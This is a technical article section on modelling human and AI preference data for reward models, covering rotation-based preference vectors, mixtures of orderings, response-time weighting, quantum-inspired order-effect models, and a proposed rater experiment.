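To represent cycles, the General Preference Model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the vector has two coordinates. To compare A with B, the model rotates A's vector counterclockwise by 90 degrees and takes its inner product with B's vector, multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. This number replaces the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula.

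For arrows of length 1, the inner product equals the sine of the angle from A counterclockwise to B. A therefore beats any response that lies less than 180 degrees ahead of it. Put A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, and

1 / (1 + e^−0.87) = 0.70

A beats B about 70% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. C also beats A at that rate, because the step from 240 to 360 degrees is another 120 degrees. The three shares add up to 211%, slightly more than any mixture of fixed rankings could produce.

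The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every arrow has its score as one coordinate and 1 as the other, so the rotation rule reduces to r(A) − r(B). The full model uses several pairs of coordinates and weights each pair according to the prompt, so accuracy might matter more for one prompt and creativity for another. It also needs less computation than a model that reads two responses at a time. Comparing 100 responses with one another takes 100 arrows, whereas the pairwise model would have to process 4,950 pairs.

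The model cannot represent a position effect. Swapping A and B only changes the sign of the sine, so the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A always add up to 100%. The probability for a pair therefore cannot be 82% in one order and 62% in the other. Developers would have to add an order term, as they would to the Bradley-Terry model.

The model resembles quantum mathematics only in form. Both use vectors, rotations and inner products, but the model's vectors represent responses, not a rater's state of mind. The model puts the inner product into the Bradley-Terry formula instead of squaring it, and choosing a response does not change any vector. It therefore does not describe how one answer affects the next.

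### How well the rotation model works

Zhang and colleagues first tested the new model on four artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rates responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The new model predicted every comparison correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. This result mainly confirms the mathematics, because no model with one score per response can get more than two-thirds of a balanced three-way cycle right. The test also used responses from the training data, though in different pairs. It shows that the model can store a cycle but doesn't show that human raters produce such cycles.

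The model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Each RewardBench item has one chosen and one rejected response, so the test contains no deliberate cycles. The improvement may simply come from the extra flexibility of using several coordinates.

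The results for training chatbots are mixed. Zhang and colleagues used each kind of reward model to train a chatbot over three rounds, and GPT-4 Turbo then judged the chatbot's answers against its own. They tested two sizes of reward model with two training methods. After the third round, the chatbot trained with the new model had the higher win rate in all four combinations, by 0.7 to 4 percentage points. But its answers were longer, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens instead of 1,969. After correcting for length, the chatbot trained with the Bradley-Terry model had the higher win rate in all four combinations, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

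AI judges tend to favor long answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, they chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, while people judging the same pairs chose it 60.2%. The higher win rates may therefore reflect the judge's bias toward length more than better answers.

### Several orderings in one dataset

Another way to represent cycles is to assume several consistent orderings instead of one set of scores. Chawla and colleagues did this mainly with choices made by language models rather than people. They asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

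The choices were more inconsistent than one set of scores with independent random errors could explain. They still were when the researchers looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time, so position effects were not the cause.

In their mixture model, the chooser first picks one of up to five orderings, each with its own probability, and then compares A and B by that ordering's scores. Each ordering also has a probability α of choosing at random:

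P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B)))

Here θ is an item's score in that ordering. To check whether the extra numbers improved prediction, the researchers hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They did this five times, hiding different pairs each time. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains for half-lives and the car dilemmas.

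The human data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about the same dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, was a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, was a preference for protecting doctors and executives, and a third made up the remaining 15%. The choices were pooled, so the components could represent different groups of people or the same people in different moods.

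An ordering can reflect factual confusion rather than values. One of the language models, DeepSeek-R1 14B, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings but forty-first in its main one, when Denver is actually the nineteenth-largest US city. Human raters with patchy knowledge could look just as divided. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across items can look like several orderings, and that nobody has independently confirmed their components. On artificial data, their method worked well with up to four orderings but less well with five.

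Ordinary comparison data may not contain enough information to find groups of raters. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that choices between pairs cannot identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Suppose half of the raters in one population rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, so pairwise choices cannot distinguish them, even though B is the favorite of half the raters in the second population and of nobody in the first.

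Collecting full rankings or linking each rater's choices would distinguish the two populations. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but C to B in the second. An anonymous code for each rater is enough to link the choices.

### Using response times

Pooled choices also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 4. A wins 54% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher, even though raters prefer B by an average of 0.4 points. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose estimating that average from how long each choice takes.

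The method uses the drift-diffusion model, a classical model in which evidence builds up to a threshold. Evidence tends to reach the threshold sooner when the preference is stronger. In the example, the raters who favor B would take about 37% less time on average than those who favor A. If we ignore response times, the model's choice probabilities match those of the Bradley-Terry formula.

Echenique and colleagues estimate the average preference by counting each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B and multiplying it by a weight that depends on the response time. The weight is large for fast choices and close to zero for very slow ones. They prove that the average of these weighted choices approaches the true average preference as the data grow, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. The proof requires all raters to have the same threshold, which the method estimates from the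 response times.

The tests used simulated choices and an older experiment in which 98 people chose between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. None of the data came from people judging AI responses. The new method tried to recover the average importance of money and delay from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, it did modestly better than Bradley-Terry. Its estimate pointed about 4 degrees away from the average of the participants' individual results, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for the Bradley-Terry estimate.

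Chatbot responses would be a harder test. A rater may need a minute to read two long answers and only a second to choose, so the total time would mostly measure reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time spent taking in the options, but that time varies with response length and the rater's reading speed. Careless raters are a bigger problem, because someone who picks the first response without reading it answers very quickly, and the method would treat that choice as a strong preference. Developers would need to remove such raters before using the weights.

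### Learning order effects with non-commuting questions

The models described so far are classical. *An inductive bias from quantum mechanics* (Gili, Alonso and Schuld, 2023) presents a machine-learning model that uses the quantum rules for a sequence of questions. Each yes-or-no question is a measurement with adjustable settings, and answering it projects the state as in the projection model. Changing the question order means applying the same measurements in a different order. Training adjusts the settings until the predicted answers match the data. The researchers simulated the model on an ordinary computer.

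Both datasets were artificial. One imitated the Clinton and Gore poll by giving each imaginary politician a likability score and moving the second politician's score halfway toward the first's. The other imitated surveys in which a specific question about bullying makes people more likely to say yes to a general one.

With two questions, the researchers started from identical measurements, so order made no difference at first. On the politician data, the measurements became less compatible during training, and more so when the order effect in the data was stronger. When the data had no order effect, they stayed compatible. On the bullying data, compatibility showed no clear relationship with the strength of the order effect, perhaps because the effects were very small.

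The researchers then trained the model on some orders of three, four or five questions and tested it on the others. Its errors on unseen orders fell during training, so some of what it learned carried over to them. But these errors remained higher than those on the training orders, and with five questions, training on more orders did not clearly help.

A simple classical rule generated the politician data, so these results do not show that quantum rules are needed. That rule also seems to break the QQ equality. Suppose the likability scores are .1 and .5, so whichever politician comes second has a score of .3. The two answers then differ in 34% of cases if the less popular politician comes first, and in 50% if the more popular one does. A model that projects the state after each answer must give the same percentage in both orders, so it cannot fit these data exactly. This may be one reason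 the strongest order effects were among the hardest to learn. Gili and colleagues did not compare their model with a classical one, and they say they were not trying to show better performance.

### Testing a quantum model on AI feedback

To be useful for AI feedback, a quantum model would have to predict people's judgments of AI responses better than simpler classical models do. The usual comparison records can't test this because they contain one answer for each pair of responses, and the projection model's distinctive predictions concern at least two answers from the same person.

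Researchers could instead ask each rater two questions about the same pair, such as "Which reply is more accurate?" and "Which reply would you rather receive?" They should randomize the order of the questions and, separately, the positions of the replies. They should also give each rater a code. Four models would then compete:

| Model | How the first question affects the second | Share of raters who pick different replies |
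|---|---|---|
| Order terms | Adds a fixed amount to one reply's lead | Usually changes with question order |
| Rater mixture with order terms | The same, but each group of raters has its own scores | Usually changes with question order |
| Copying and reversing | Some raters repeat or reverse their first choice | Same in both orders |
| Projection model | The first answer changes the state of mind | Same in both orders |

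Random assignment gives both question orders the same mix of raters, so without order terms the mixture would predict no question-order effect.

For example, suppose raters are asked which of two replies is more accurate and which they would rather receive. On the accuracy question, 70% choose reply A when that question comes first, and on the preference question, 60% choose A when that one comes first. Suppose also that coming second adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing A on either question, and that each rater's two answers are otherwise independent. Then 41.5% of raters pick different replies when the accuracy question comes first, and 44.1% do when it comes second. Researchers would need about 5,600 raters in each order to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this difference.

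If the two shares were equal, the projection model and the classical model of copying and reversing would both remain possible. A third question could help distinguish them. Three questions can be asked in six orders, so researchers could fit both models to the answers from four orders and predict the answers in the other two. They should test the predictions on new raters and new pairs of replies, so that neither model benefits from fitting individual tastes.
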